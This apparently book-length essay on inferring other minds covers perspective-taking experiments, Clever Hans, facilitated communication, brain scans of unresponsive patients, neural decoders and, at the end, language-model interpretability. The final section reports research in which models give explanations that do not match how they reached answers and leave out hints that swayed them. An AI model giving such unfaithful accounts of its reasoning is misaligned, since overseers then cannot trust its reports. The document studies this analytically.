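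How much this matters depends on which reports we distrust. Hurlburt distrusts people's general claims about their experience, but thinks that careful reports of single moments can be largely accurate. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who interviewed one of these volunteers with Hurlburt for their book *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), is more doubtful even about those reports. If Hurlburt is right, his evidence counts heavily against "I always think in words" but much less against "I was wondering whether he liked me". Even then, an unsymbolised thought poses another problem, because the thinker has to choose words for it when she writes it down, and the raters compare her partner's guess with those words.

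### Knowing too much

Experimenters can avoid relying on such reports by controlling what the thinker has in mind. *Tappers and Listeners*, from The Pastor's Workshop, describes how Elizabeth Newton did this in her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. "Tappers" chose from a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped the rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. Listeners identified three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5 per cent. According to another summary with the same title, the tappers had predicted 50 per cent.

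A tapper hears the melody in her head as she knocks, and finds it hard to imagine how the knocks sound without it. The listener hears only the knocks, which could fit many songs. Someone who ignored the knocking and picked titles at random from the tappers' list would have got about five right. Newton's study is an unpublished dissertation that most people know from retellings, so the exact size of the gap deserves some caution, but later, better-controlled experiments found the same kind of error.

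Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people judge how something seems to someone else by starting from how it seems to them and adjusting in small steps. In their account, people stop at the first estimate that seems plausible, which is usually still too close to their own view.

To test this, Epley and colleagues wrote twelve stories about a man called Tom. In one, Tom sees a comedian on a friend's recommendation, then leaves a message telling another friend, Steve, that he has to see for himself "how hilarious he really is". Some participants had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, so they knew whether he was being sarcastic. Steve didn't know, and he would hear the same flat voice either way. A participant who fully ignored what she knew would make the same prediction about Steve whichever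 version she had read.

In the first experiment, the 70 participants included in the analysis either said what Tom meant or predicted how the listener would take it. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), judgements of what Tom meant averaged 0.61 after the bad events and −0.52 after the good ones. Predictions for the listener averaged 0.34 and −0.27. So participants corrected for the listener's ignorance, but only about half as much as they should have.

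In the second experiment, 96 students predicted whether the listener would hear sarcasm, and half of them had only three seconds to answer.

| | Predicted sarcasm after a bad event | Predicted sarcasm after a good event |
|---|---|---|
| Three seconds to answer | 66% | 28% |
| Told to take their time | 50% | 45% |

Among the students who took their time, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The hurried students also took longer to answer that the listener would disagree with them (about 1.01 seconds) than that he would agree (0.82 seconds), as we would expect if predicting disagreement requires more steps.

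A reward had a similar effect. Sixty-one students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated what percentage of people could tell them apart without labels. The average estimate was 65 per cent. It fell to 54 per cent among students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate. Of the 32 people who had earlier tried it without labels, half got it right, as expected from guessing.

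These results suggest that people can largely overcome this error if they have time and a reason to try. But the task was unusually easy in that participants only had to realise that other people lacked a piece of information, not work out what those people were thinking instead.

### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described some of the experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* to 336 people. About 68 per cent predicted that participants who followed this advice would be more accurate than participants who got no special instructions, and 16 per cent predicted that they would be less accurate.

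Eyal and colleagues reported 25 experiments. In some, people judged strangers' emotions from their faces or postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. In others, they predicted which activities, jokes or works of art someone would like, often their own partner. Across all the experiments, people who tried to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse than the rest, by about 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The effect was not consistent across experiments, so it is safer to conclude that taking perspective didn't help than that it did harm.

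Imagining the other person's perspective did make people less egocentric on some tests, but that does not necessarily make them more accurate. When two people have similar opinions, either can predict the other's quite well by assuming they agree. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by giving their own. Someone who stops relying on her own opinion needs a better basis for her predictions, and imagination does not reliably provide one.

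The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one member predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

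| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Without asking, couples who had been together for ten years on average did only moderately better than chance, which would give about 2.9 right answers. Asking about every statement added nearly four right answers, but predictors still made mistakes because they had discussed their partners' opinions in words and had to guess the numbers. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the statements had little to do with one another and learning one opinion didn't help them predict another.

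The predictors were hardly aware of this. All five groups thought they had got between 12 and 15 right, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, draws the same conclusion from a wider range of research, that asking is the most widely effective method but people using it seem largely unable to tell that it is.

The comparison is a little unfair as a test of imagination, as Eyal and colleagues recognise. Their control groups were also trying to predict what someone else thought, and must have considered that person's point of view to some extent. The experiments therefore show only that a deliberate extra effort doesn't improve accuracy. We might still do worse with no idea of other people's perspectives at all. Most of the questions also concerned emotions or lasting opinions. Nobody had to guess a passing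 thought, which the only person able to report it may already have forgotten.

### Three hundred people and their own speed

People's own way of thinking could also bias their judgements, for example if quick thinkers expect everyone else to be quick. Berke and colleagues looked for this bias in their 2024 experiment with the Rush Hour puzzles. Observers judged how much of Alex's pause he had spent daydreaming, then solved six other puzzles themselves while a computer timed them. Of the 300 observers, 294 said they had tried to solve Alex's puzzles in their heads. If they had judged him by their own speed, the faster solvers should have attributed more of each pause to daydreaming, producing a negative correlation between solving time and daydreaming judgements.

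Berke and colleagues found no such correlation. Among the 202 people who had solved the four easiest puzzles and were not unusually slow, the correlation was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16). When they used their model to allow for the puzzles' difficulty, they could include 282 people, and the correlation was 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16). Each person's speed also predicted their judgement of each video no better than randomly swapped speeds did.

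The result is good evidence against a large bias. Even at the lower end of the first interval, observers' speed would account for only 1.4 per cent of the variation in their average judgements (0.12 squared). A smaller bias could still exist, because six puzzles give an imprecise measure of a person's speed, and six videos give an imprecise measure of their judgements. If half of the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as about −0.1, which the second analysis can exclude but the first can't.

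The experiment also can't show why the correlation is missing. Perhaps people solve the puzzle, notice how long it took, and correct for being faster or slower than average. Or they may not use their own time, since each video ended with the solution and an observer could have judged the difficulty from the number of moves. The difference matters for simulation theory because on the first explanation people simulate and correct the result, while on the second their attempts at the puzzle may not have affected their judgements.

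Speed is probably one of the easiest differences to correct for, since it only requires scaling a time up or down. Berke and colleagues point out that other differences are harder. A beginner may not know which strategies an expert would use, and someone who finds the answer by luck may not know how long it would have taken otherwise. Because Alex was fictional, the lack of bias also doesn't mean the judgements were accurate.

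### When the observer supplies the answer

None of these observers influenced the other person's behaviour. An observer can be even more wrong when he unknowingly produces the output he interprets.

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission that examined Hans in 1904 found no trickery. Hans could often answer other people's questions when von Osten was away, so von Osten's presence could not explain the horse's success.

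The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested what Hans could do when nobody present knew the answer. In one series, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Neither man knew the other's number. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. After each attempt, the men told each other their numbers and repeated the problem, and Hans got 29 out of 31 of these repeats right.

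Pfungst watched the questioners and saw that they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then relaxed with a tiny upward movement of the head when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement. Pfungst later played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of a number. All but two of 25 people revealed their number by moving, and most did not know they had moved.

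Years of right answers gave von Osten no reason to believe his horse could add rather than just watch a questioner who knew the sum, because either ability would produce the same answers. Pfungst distinguished the two by having the numbers whispered to the horse so that no questioner knew the sum. Only a horse that could add would still have answered correctly.

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who cannot speak, believing that she is only steadying it while he types on a keyboard. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. People who had never shown any sign that they could read seemed to produce fluent sentences, and their parents thought they were finally learning what their children had been thinking. Some of the typed messages accused family members of sexual abuse.

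In one such case, the speech pathologist Howard Shane tested a teenage girl and her helper, Janyce Boynton. He showed the girl a key and Boynton a cup, and they typed "cup". Boynton had believed the words were the girl's. She gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a larger test with twelve autistic people and nine helpers in New York State. The speaker looked at a picture of an everyday object and typed its name, while the helper saw the same picture, a different one or none. When the two pictures differed, every correct name was for the picture the helper had seen. Wheeler said in the television documentary *Prisoners of Silence* (1993) that in 180 trials the speakers themselves did not give one correct response.

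Barbara Montee and colleagues got the same result in 1995 with seven pairs who had worked together regularly. The typed answers were right when the helper had the same information as the speaker, but never when she had no information or false information. When she had been given false information, the answers matched it.

Ralf Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the controlled studies in 2014 and concluded that the helpers had composed the messages. A further review by Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues, covering 2014 to 2018, found no new evidence that the disabled people had composed them.

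Defenders of facilitated communication replied that the tests made the speakers anxious, or that the speakers had trouble finding words on demand. Either problem could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not how someone who saw a key came to type the name of an object that only the helper had seen.

The helpers were not pretending. Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 2003 how easily this can happen to anyone. They asked students to rest their fingers on a partner's and press "yes" or "no" in response to any slight movements they felt. The partner was working for the experimenters and could not hear the questions, yet the students got most of the easy questions right and attributed their answers partly to the partner.

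These results show that the typed sentences were no evidence of what the disabled people were thinking, but they do not show that those people had no thoughts or could not read. A family that stopped trusting the messages was left with the same generic claim as before, that their child was thinking *something*.

### Where filling-in does well

An observer guesses more accurately when he can see what the other person is responding to. In a 2017 study by Haotian Zhou and colleagues, people guessed how someone felt about a series of emotional pictures. They were much more accurate if they saw the pictures than if they watched a video of the person's face, although they greatly overestimated how much they could learn from the face. Seeing the pictures helped because most people react to them in much the same way. So the passenger on the train would probably learn more from reading the woman's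 crossword than from studying her expression, but the crossword would help less if she was thinking about something else.

Having a similar mind can help for the same reason. Hoch's couples could have relied on their own opinions because partners mostly agreed. Berke and colleagues wonder whether people with typical minds are better at understanding others because their own thinking resembles other people's more closely. But observers can easily overestimate how similar they are to someone, and the success of male friends suggests that knowing the facts of someone's life may matter more than being similar to them.

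Even a weak clue may be enough when the list of candidates is short. Newton's listeners could have named any song they had ever heard, but a listener who knew the song was either "Happy Birthday" or "The Star-Spangled Banner" would hardly ever go wrong. A short list also makes success look more impressive than it is. Someone who picks one of four words to describe a photograph of a pair of eyes will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. And if the true thought isn't on the list, the observer will choose a wrong one, perhaps with great confidence.

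Feedback is one of the few kinds of training that seem to improve people's guesses about passing thoughts. According to a summary of an interview with Ickes by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, he found a gain of 10 per cent when people learned immediately what the other person had been thinking. If that means ten points on his scale, the gain is about as large as the advantage close friends have over strangers. If it means a tenth, a stranger's score would rise from 20 to 22.

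Feedback helps only if it doesn't come from the observer. Von Osten got answers from Hans every day, and they were usually right, but Hans was responding to von Osten's own unintended cues. The helpers at the keyboard could ask "Is that what you meant?", but they were also typing the replies.

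## What brain activity adds when a person cannot answer

In facilitated communication, the helper supplied the words without knowing it. Brain scanning does not require a helper, so it may be a better way to find out what a silent person is thinking. The hardest test is a patient with no purposeful behaviour. After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but they never follow a command or show any other sign of awareness at the bedside. Doctors call this the vegetative state.

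### Tennis and the house

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that she was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. They asked her to spend 30 seconds at a time imagining that she was playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house.

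When they mentioned tennis, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. When they mentioned the house, it rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places, and in parts of the parietal and premotor cortex. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* reports that the researchers could not distinguish her activity from that of healthy people doing the same tasks.

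In a 2010 study, Martin Monti and colleagues gave both tasks to 54 patients. Five showed the expected activity in at least one task, and four of the five had a diagnosis of vegetative state. The researchers then asked one of the five, a man who had been in a traffic accident years before, to answer questions by imagining one activity for "yes" and the other for "no". They asked him six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. From his brain activity, they could read the correct answer to five questions but no clear answer to the sixth.

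The researchers could check these answers with his family. If he had chosen between the two activities at random, he would have had a one in 32 chance of getting all five right. Once a patient has passed a test like this, it is reasonable to ask him something nobody else knows, such as whether he is in pain.

### Could the words alone produce the activity?

Critics of the 2006 study suggested that the word "tennis" might automatically trigger activity in movement areas, without the woman deciding to imagine anything. In healthy people, the brain responds to many words the person isn't paying attention to. *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury* likewise notes that in tests where patients only listen, sounds can cause brain activity without the patient's cooperation.

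Owen and his colleagues replied that automatic responses to words fade within seconds, whereas the woman's brain activity lasted the full 30 seconds and stopped when they told her to rest. They also found that sentences such as "The man enjoyed playing tennis", which mention tennis but contain no instruction, did not produce the same activity in a healthy volunteer.

The 2010 study provides a stronger reply. The researchers cued each of the man's responses with only the word "answer", so the cue could not explain why his brain activity changed from one question to the next. He had to understand the question, remember the code and keep up the right activity. We may still wonder how rich his experience was, but it is hard to deny that he was thinking.

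### How many patients can do this

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, included 241 patients at six centres who did not follow commands at the bedside. Some were in a coma or vegetative state, while others showed slight signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The researchers gave them commands during fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. Brain activity showed a response in 60 of the 241 patients (25 per cent), including 28 of the 140 in a coma or vegetative state (20 per cent). *Can she hear me?*, a later review, also gives the rate as up to one in four.

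The true rate could be higher, because the test misses many people who are aware. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who did respond at the bedside, and only 43 (38 per cent) responded in the scanner or on EEG. Repeatedly imagining tennis for half a minute at a time takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once.

We therefore learn much more from a positive result than from a negative one. Suppose the test detects 38 per cent of aware patients and wrongly classifies 5 per cent of unaware patients as aware. If we first give a patient an even chance of being aware, a positive result raises that chance to 88 per cent, but a negative result lowers it only to 39 per cent.

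The rate also varied from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways. In patients who had both fMRI and EEG, the two methods agreed barely more often than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate or that the methods may measure different things. So the 25 per cent figure applies to these patients and tests, and may not hold in an ordinary hospital.

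### The instruction supplies the content

The researchers could infer from these scans that the patient was imagining playing tennis because they had told her to. Without that instruction, the same activity would not have shown that she was thinking about tennis, because she might have been imagining swimming or waving to a friend. Even with the instruction, the scans do not show whether she was serving or returning the ball, or whom she was playing against.

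In the yes/no code, too, the man's brain activity selected one of two answers, and the question supplied everything else. "My father's name is Alexander" is a specific thought, but at most one bit of it came from the scanner. This is still a great improvement on the bedside, where his family had no way to get an answer from him.

A patient can also show that he has worked something out. In *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI* (Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues, 2012), researchers gave a reasoning task to a patient who could already follow imagery instructions, and confirmed that he had deduced the logical answer. Here the instruction stated the problem but not the solution, though the researchers still had to know both in advance to recognise the solution in the scan.

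### Watching the same film

In 2014, Lorina Naci and colleagues tried to do without instructions by showing people a shortened version of a Hitchcock television drama, "Bang! You're Dead", in which a small boy carries a loaded revolver that he thinks is a toy. Activity in frontal and parietal regions rose and fell at similar times across healthy viewers. It tended to be higher at moments that other viewers rated as more suspenseful and when the film interfered more with a second task.

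The researchers then showed the film to two unresponsive patients. One man had been unresponsive for 16 years, and his frontal and parietal activity followed the same course as in the healthy viewers. In the other patient, only activity in the areas that process sound matched theirs.

A soundtrack can activate hearing areas in someone who understands nothing, so the man's frontal and parietal activity is much better evidence that he was following the story. But we still rely on the film to infer what he was thinking. We know that healthy viewers worry about the revolver because we have seen the film and can ask them. If the man's activity rose when theirs did, he may have been worrying about it too, or he may have noticed only that something tense was happening. If he had spent the eight minutes thinking about his mother, his activity would not have matched theirs, and we could not have learned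 why from the comparison.

### From an active region to a mental process

Naci's conclusion depends partly on what frontal and parietal activity usually means. In an ordinary experiment, researchers give people a task and see which brain regions become active. Inferring what someone was doing from an active region goes the other way, so neuroscientists call it a reverse inference.

In 2006 Russell Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how strong such an inference is. His example was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He counted how many brain-imaging comparisons in a database of published results had found activity there.

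| Type of comparison | Active | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

Broca's area was active in 19 per cent of the language comparisons (166 ÷ 869) and 8.5 per cent of the others (199 ÷ 2,353). So activity there is about 2.3 times as likely if language is involved. If we start with an even chance that someone is using language, seeing the activity raises it to 69 per cent:

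0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69

This is a modest gain for one of the best-known links between a brain region and a function. The result also depends on the prior. If we start from 27 per cent, the share of comparisons in the database that concerned language, the probability that the person is using language rises to only 45 per cent (166 ÷ 365), so they are still more likely to be doing something else.

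Other regions are even less informative. Researchers used to treat activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, but as *When fixing problems kills personal development* explains, effort without conflict activates it too. The same article argues that some scientists went too far in rejecting all reverse inferences. The strength of an inference depends on what else could have caused the activity, and a good experiment can rule out some of those causes. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that the prior should account for the task. The tennis test works so well because, although many things activate the supplementary motor area, few of them start when someone says "tennis" and stop half a minute later when she says "relax".

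Even a perfect reverse inference from activity in Broca's area would show only that a person was using language, not what she was saying to herself.

### Sentences from brain activity

To recover content, researchers record a person's brain activity while she hears, reads or types sentences the researchers already know. They train a program, called a decoder, to link patterns across many brain measurements to those sentences, then test it on new recordings.

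Jerry Tang and colleagues published an influential fMRI decoder in 2023. It worked in three steps:

1. A language model proposed several ways to continue the sentence so far.
2. A second model, fitted to hours of recordings from the same listener, predicted the brain activity that each continuation would cause.
3. The decoder kept the continuations whose predictions best matched the actual recording.

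One listener heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The gist is right, and the language model could hardly have produced it without the brain recording. But the listener had heard nothing about starting to learn, and a reader who saw only the output could not tell which parts to believe.

Newer decoders produce more accurate text. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2, which decodes sentences as people type them. It uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Nine volunteers typed about 22,000 sentences over ten hours each. The decoder's average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true sentence)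 was 39 per cent. For the best participant, Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives a word accuracy of 78 per cent.

*Myovox* (2026) reports that the part of Brain2Qwerty v2 that reads the brain signals had a word error rate of 55 per cent by itself. Adding a simple language model reduced this to 43 per cent, and a large one reduced it to 39. But the large model raised the share of wrong letters from 28 to 31 per cent. If someone types "tram" and the signals yield "trxm", for instance, a language model might change this to "train", which is a real word but has more wrong letters.

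The first version of Brain2Qwerty, described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), once turned a mistyped sentence into the one the participant had meant to type. The decoder may have picked up her intention rather than her finger movements, or the correction may have come from the system's language model, since language models are good at fixing typing errors. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could give the language model only the mistyped letters. If it restored the intended sentence, the correction would not be evidence that her intention was in the brain signal.

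### A decoder that did not need the brain

A decoder can also get words right by using clues that the experiment supplies by accident. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on recordings from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. The decoder used three seconds of recording from the start of each word and decoded all the words of a sentence together, which worked much better than decoding them one by one.

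Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that most of the improvement came from clues about word length. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring three-second stretches of recording overlap. By lining up the shared part, a program can work out how much time passed between one word and the next. This helps it identify the word, since "the" is much shorter than "yesterday", but the timing has nothing to do with the listener's brain.

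To test this, they replaced the MEG recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity but cut them at the same points. The decoder had to identify the 50 most frequent words.

| Signal | Words decoded together, with overlap | Overlap removed or words decoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 22.3% correct | 9.5% correct |
| Artificial | 22.0% correct | 5.8% correct |

A model that received only the times between words scored 22.9 per cent. The original study's results fit this explanation. In two of its nine datasets, every word appeared on a screen for the same length of time, and those were the only two where decoding the words together didn't help.

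This doesn't mean that all such decoders ignore brain activity. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran a similar check on the first Brain2Qwerty and found that timing explained little of its success. They also built a decoder that handles each word separately and so can't use the shortcut. They tested it on sentences a patient might need, such as requests for water. They assembled these sentences from brain recordings of a volunteer hearing the individual words in audiobooks and other speech. They gave the decoder the number of words in each sentence, the time each word began, and five recordings of each word. It chose from 92 possible words.

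| What the decoder used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings only | 74.3% |
| Both | 36.6% |
| Language model with another word's brain response | 88.3% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |

These figures show that a language model can make a decoder more accurate without accounting for all of its accuracy. Neither the language model nor the brain responses were much use alone. Together they halved the errors, but only when the brain responses were matched to the right words.

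The error rate also depended on the instructions to the language model. It was 36.6 per cent when they described the patient's situation and 55.2 per cent when they were generic. Describing the situation helps if the patient wants water, but if she is thinking about her garden, it will push the output towards a request for care, and her family may believe it.

In all these studies, the researchers knew what the person was hearing or typing. Inner speech is closer to the thoughts of someone who sits in silence. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported decoding imagined sentences from electrodes implanted in the motor cortex of people with severe paralysis. They also detected some inner speech they had not asked for, such as numbers while a participant silently counted shapes on a screen. This is progress towards decoding uninstructed thoughts, although the counting task had already narrowed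 the possible thoughts to numbers.

### Pictures from brain activity

Programs that turn brain activity into pictures have the same difficulty. Most of the recent ones first translate the activity into a list of features that describe an image, then pass the list to an image generator. The generator has learned from a vast number of pictures what a giraffe or a tennis court looks like. If the brain signal conveys little more than "giraffe", the generator can fill in the markings, the trees and the light.

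Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two well-known methods of this type. The original study of one method had generated five images for each picture and presented the closest match. When Shirakawa and colleagues followed the same procedure with shuffled brain data, which no longer held any information about what the person had seen, they still got convincing images.

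They also found that the standard set of photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as skiing, aeroplanes and giraffes, and that the same groups appeared in both training and testing. When they left a group out of training, the decoder often failed to identify that group even once. On a different set of pictures, both methods turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes that looked nothing like them. An older method without a text-guided generator produced images that were less realistic but closer to the originals.

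In a final test, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the correct features of each picture instead of features decoded from brain activity. The resulting images had the right subject but did not look much like the originals. So even with a perfect reading of the brain, these methods would not have shown what the person saw.

Imagined pictures are even harder to decode. *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review by Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), compares published results in which human judges decided which of two images better matched a target, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best method for imagined pictures scored 78 per cent on those and 84 per cent on pictures people saw. Another scored 83 per cent on seen pictures but 57 per cent on imagined ones, so a decoder that works well for seeing may hardly work for imagining.

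In every study where the researchers could compare the output with a target picture, people recalled a picture they had memorised, usually in response to a cue such as a letter. As with tennis and the house, the experimenters had chosen the content. When people invent a picture, there is nothing to compare the output with. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking them to draw or describe it afterwards, which a patient who can't communicate could not do.

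### Tracing a detail to the brain

Suppose a woman looks at a photograph of a child on a beach with a red kite, and a decoder produces a picture of the same scene. To find out whether the red kite came from her brain activity, we need to know how often the decoder would have drawn one anyway.

A realistic-looking kite is almost no evidence that the reconstruction is genuine. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) illustrate this in *Phantom Evidence* with invented but plausible figures. If a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95 per cent of the time and a spurious one 90 per cent of the time, a realistic image is only 1.06 times as likely from a genuine reconstruction as from a spurious one. Being able to use the output to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates is much stronger evidence. A genuine reconstruction might succeed 90 per cent of the time and a spurious one 1 per cent, which makes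 success 90 times as likely with a genuine one. They add that processing a recording cannot increase the information it contains about what the person saw.

The candidates must also be similar to one another. Suppose a decoder always recognises the category of a picture but nothing else about it, and the test pictures are divided equally among ten categories. If it has to choose between the true picture and a randomly selected alternative, the two will belong to different categories nine times out of ten, and it will choose correctly. In the remaining cases it will be right half the time. It will therefore score 95 per cent without being able to tell apart two pictures from the same category.

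Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the whole decoder with brain activity from a different trial while keeping everything else the same, including the generator's random numbers. If the score doesn't fall, the decoder is not using the brain activity. The second recording should sometimes come from a picture in the same category, such as another beach. If the score falls only when the category changes, the decoder is getting only the category from the brain activity, and the generator is filling in the rest. Researchers should also decide in advance how many images to generate and which to show. Of the ten studies Zhang and colleagues examined, only one fully reported such a control.

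Passing this test would show that something more specific than the category came from the brain, but it might have been the position of the horizon. To establish that the kite's colour came from the brain, we would need to show the woman photographs that differ only in that colour and see whether the colour in the output changes to match. Similarly, if a decoder produces "my sister is coming on Tuesday", we would want to know whether it produces "Wednesday" when only the day in the original sentence changes.

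Researchers can run these tests with a volunteer because they know what she saw or heard, but they can't run them on the private thoughts of an unresponsive patient. Zhang and colleagues warn that doctors could mistake a convincing image for evidence that the patient is aware, or a failed one for evidence that she is not.

If she can use the tennis and house code, however, researchers could check the decoder's output with her. If it suggests that she has been thinking about her sister, they could ask her whether she has, along with some questions about other people. Each answer would be only a yes or no, but none of it would come from a language model or an image generator.

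## What a language model is thinking

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Researchers can record all its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a living brain. Researchers can also change some of those numbers and run the same input again. But the numbers have no labels, so someone has to work out what they represent.

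Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Evidence from inside the model points to a different method from the one children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. An observer would probably assume that the model used the school method, and the model also described that method when researchers asked how it had got the answer.

### How the model adds

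Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a more readable replacement for part of the network. A neuron in the original often responds to several unrelated things, but many of the replacement's 30 million "features" respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how the features influenced one another and the answer.

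They found two paths running in parallel:

- *Rough size.* Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- *Last digit.* Features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 lead to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying anything. The same features were active in the conversation where it then described carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but nobody had written instructions for doing sums inside a network.

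Because the replacement may differ from the original model, the researchers also changed features in the original and watched what it did. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, like 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the labels are only roughly right.

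A better test used a text with no explicit sum. The model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and the feature for 6 + 9 was active again. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't add by the school method, and correct answers alone could not have provided it. But the researchers' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed a small part of what the model was doing. It also showed how the model was adding 36 and 59, but we knew that it was adding those numbers because someone had asked it to.

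### Whether written reasoning helps

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is output, just as "95" and the reply about carrying the 1 are, so it is evidence about the model's thinking only if it is suitably connected with what produced the answer. It seems to reveal much more than "95" does, and unlike the reply about carrying the 1, it comes before the answer and may have helped to produce it.

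Researchers often test this connection with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion or a note in the question's hidden data. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5 per cent for hints about what the model had supposedly answered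 before.

These figures depend on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their answers. That may be so, but a keyword search can't distinguish "the professor's opinion persuaded me" from "the professor is wrong".

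In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They generated many chains of thought for each question with three small models. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90 per cent in one model but below 50 per cent in the other two. For hints in hidden data or visual marks, generating more texts hardly raised that chance.

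The 90 per cent figure does not show that any single text is likely to mention the hint. If each text had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, at least one of 16 would do so 89 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer has only the text that preceded that answer. Another run may mention the hint because it reached the same answer in a different way.

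Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is stronger. They took texts that had failed the hint test, replaced each with three dots, and asked the model to answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60 per cent. In those cases the text had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. But a text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it.

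### Reasoning that helps without making sense

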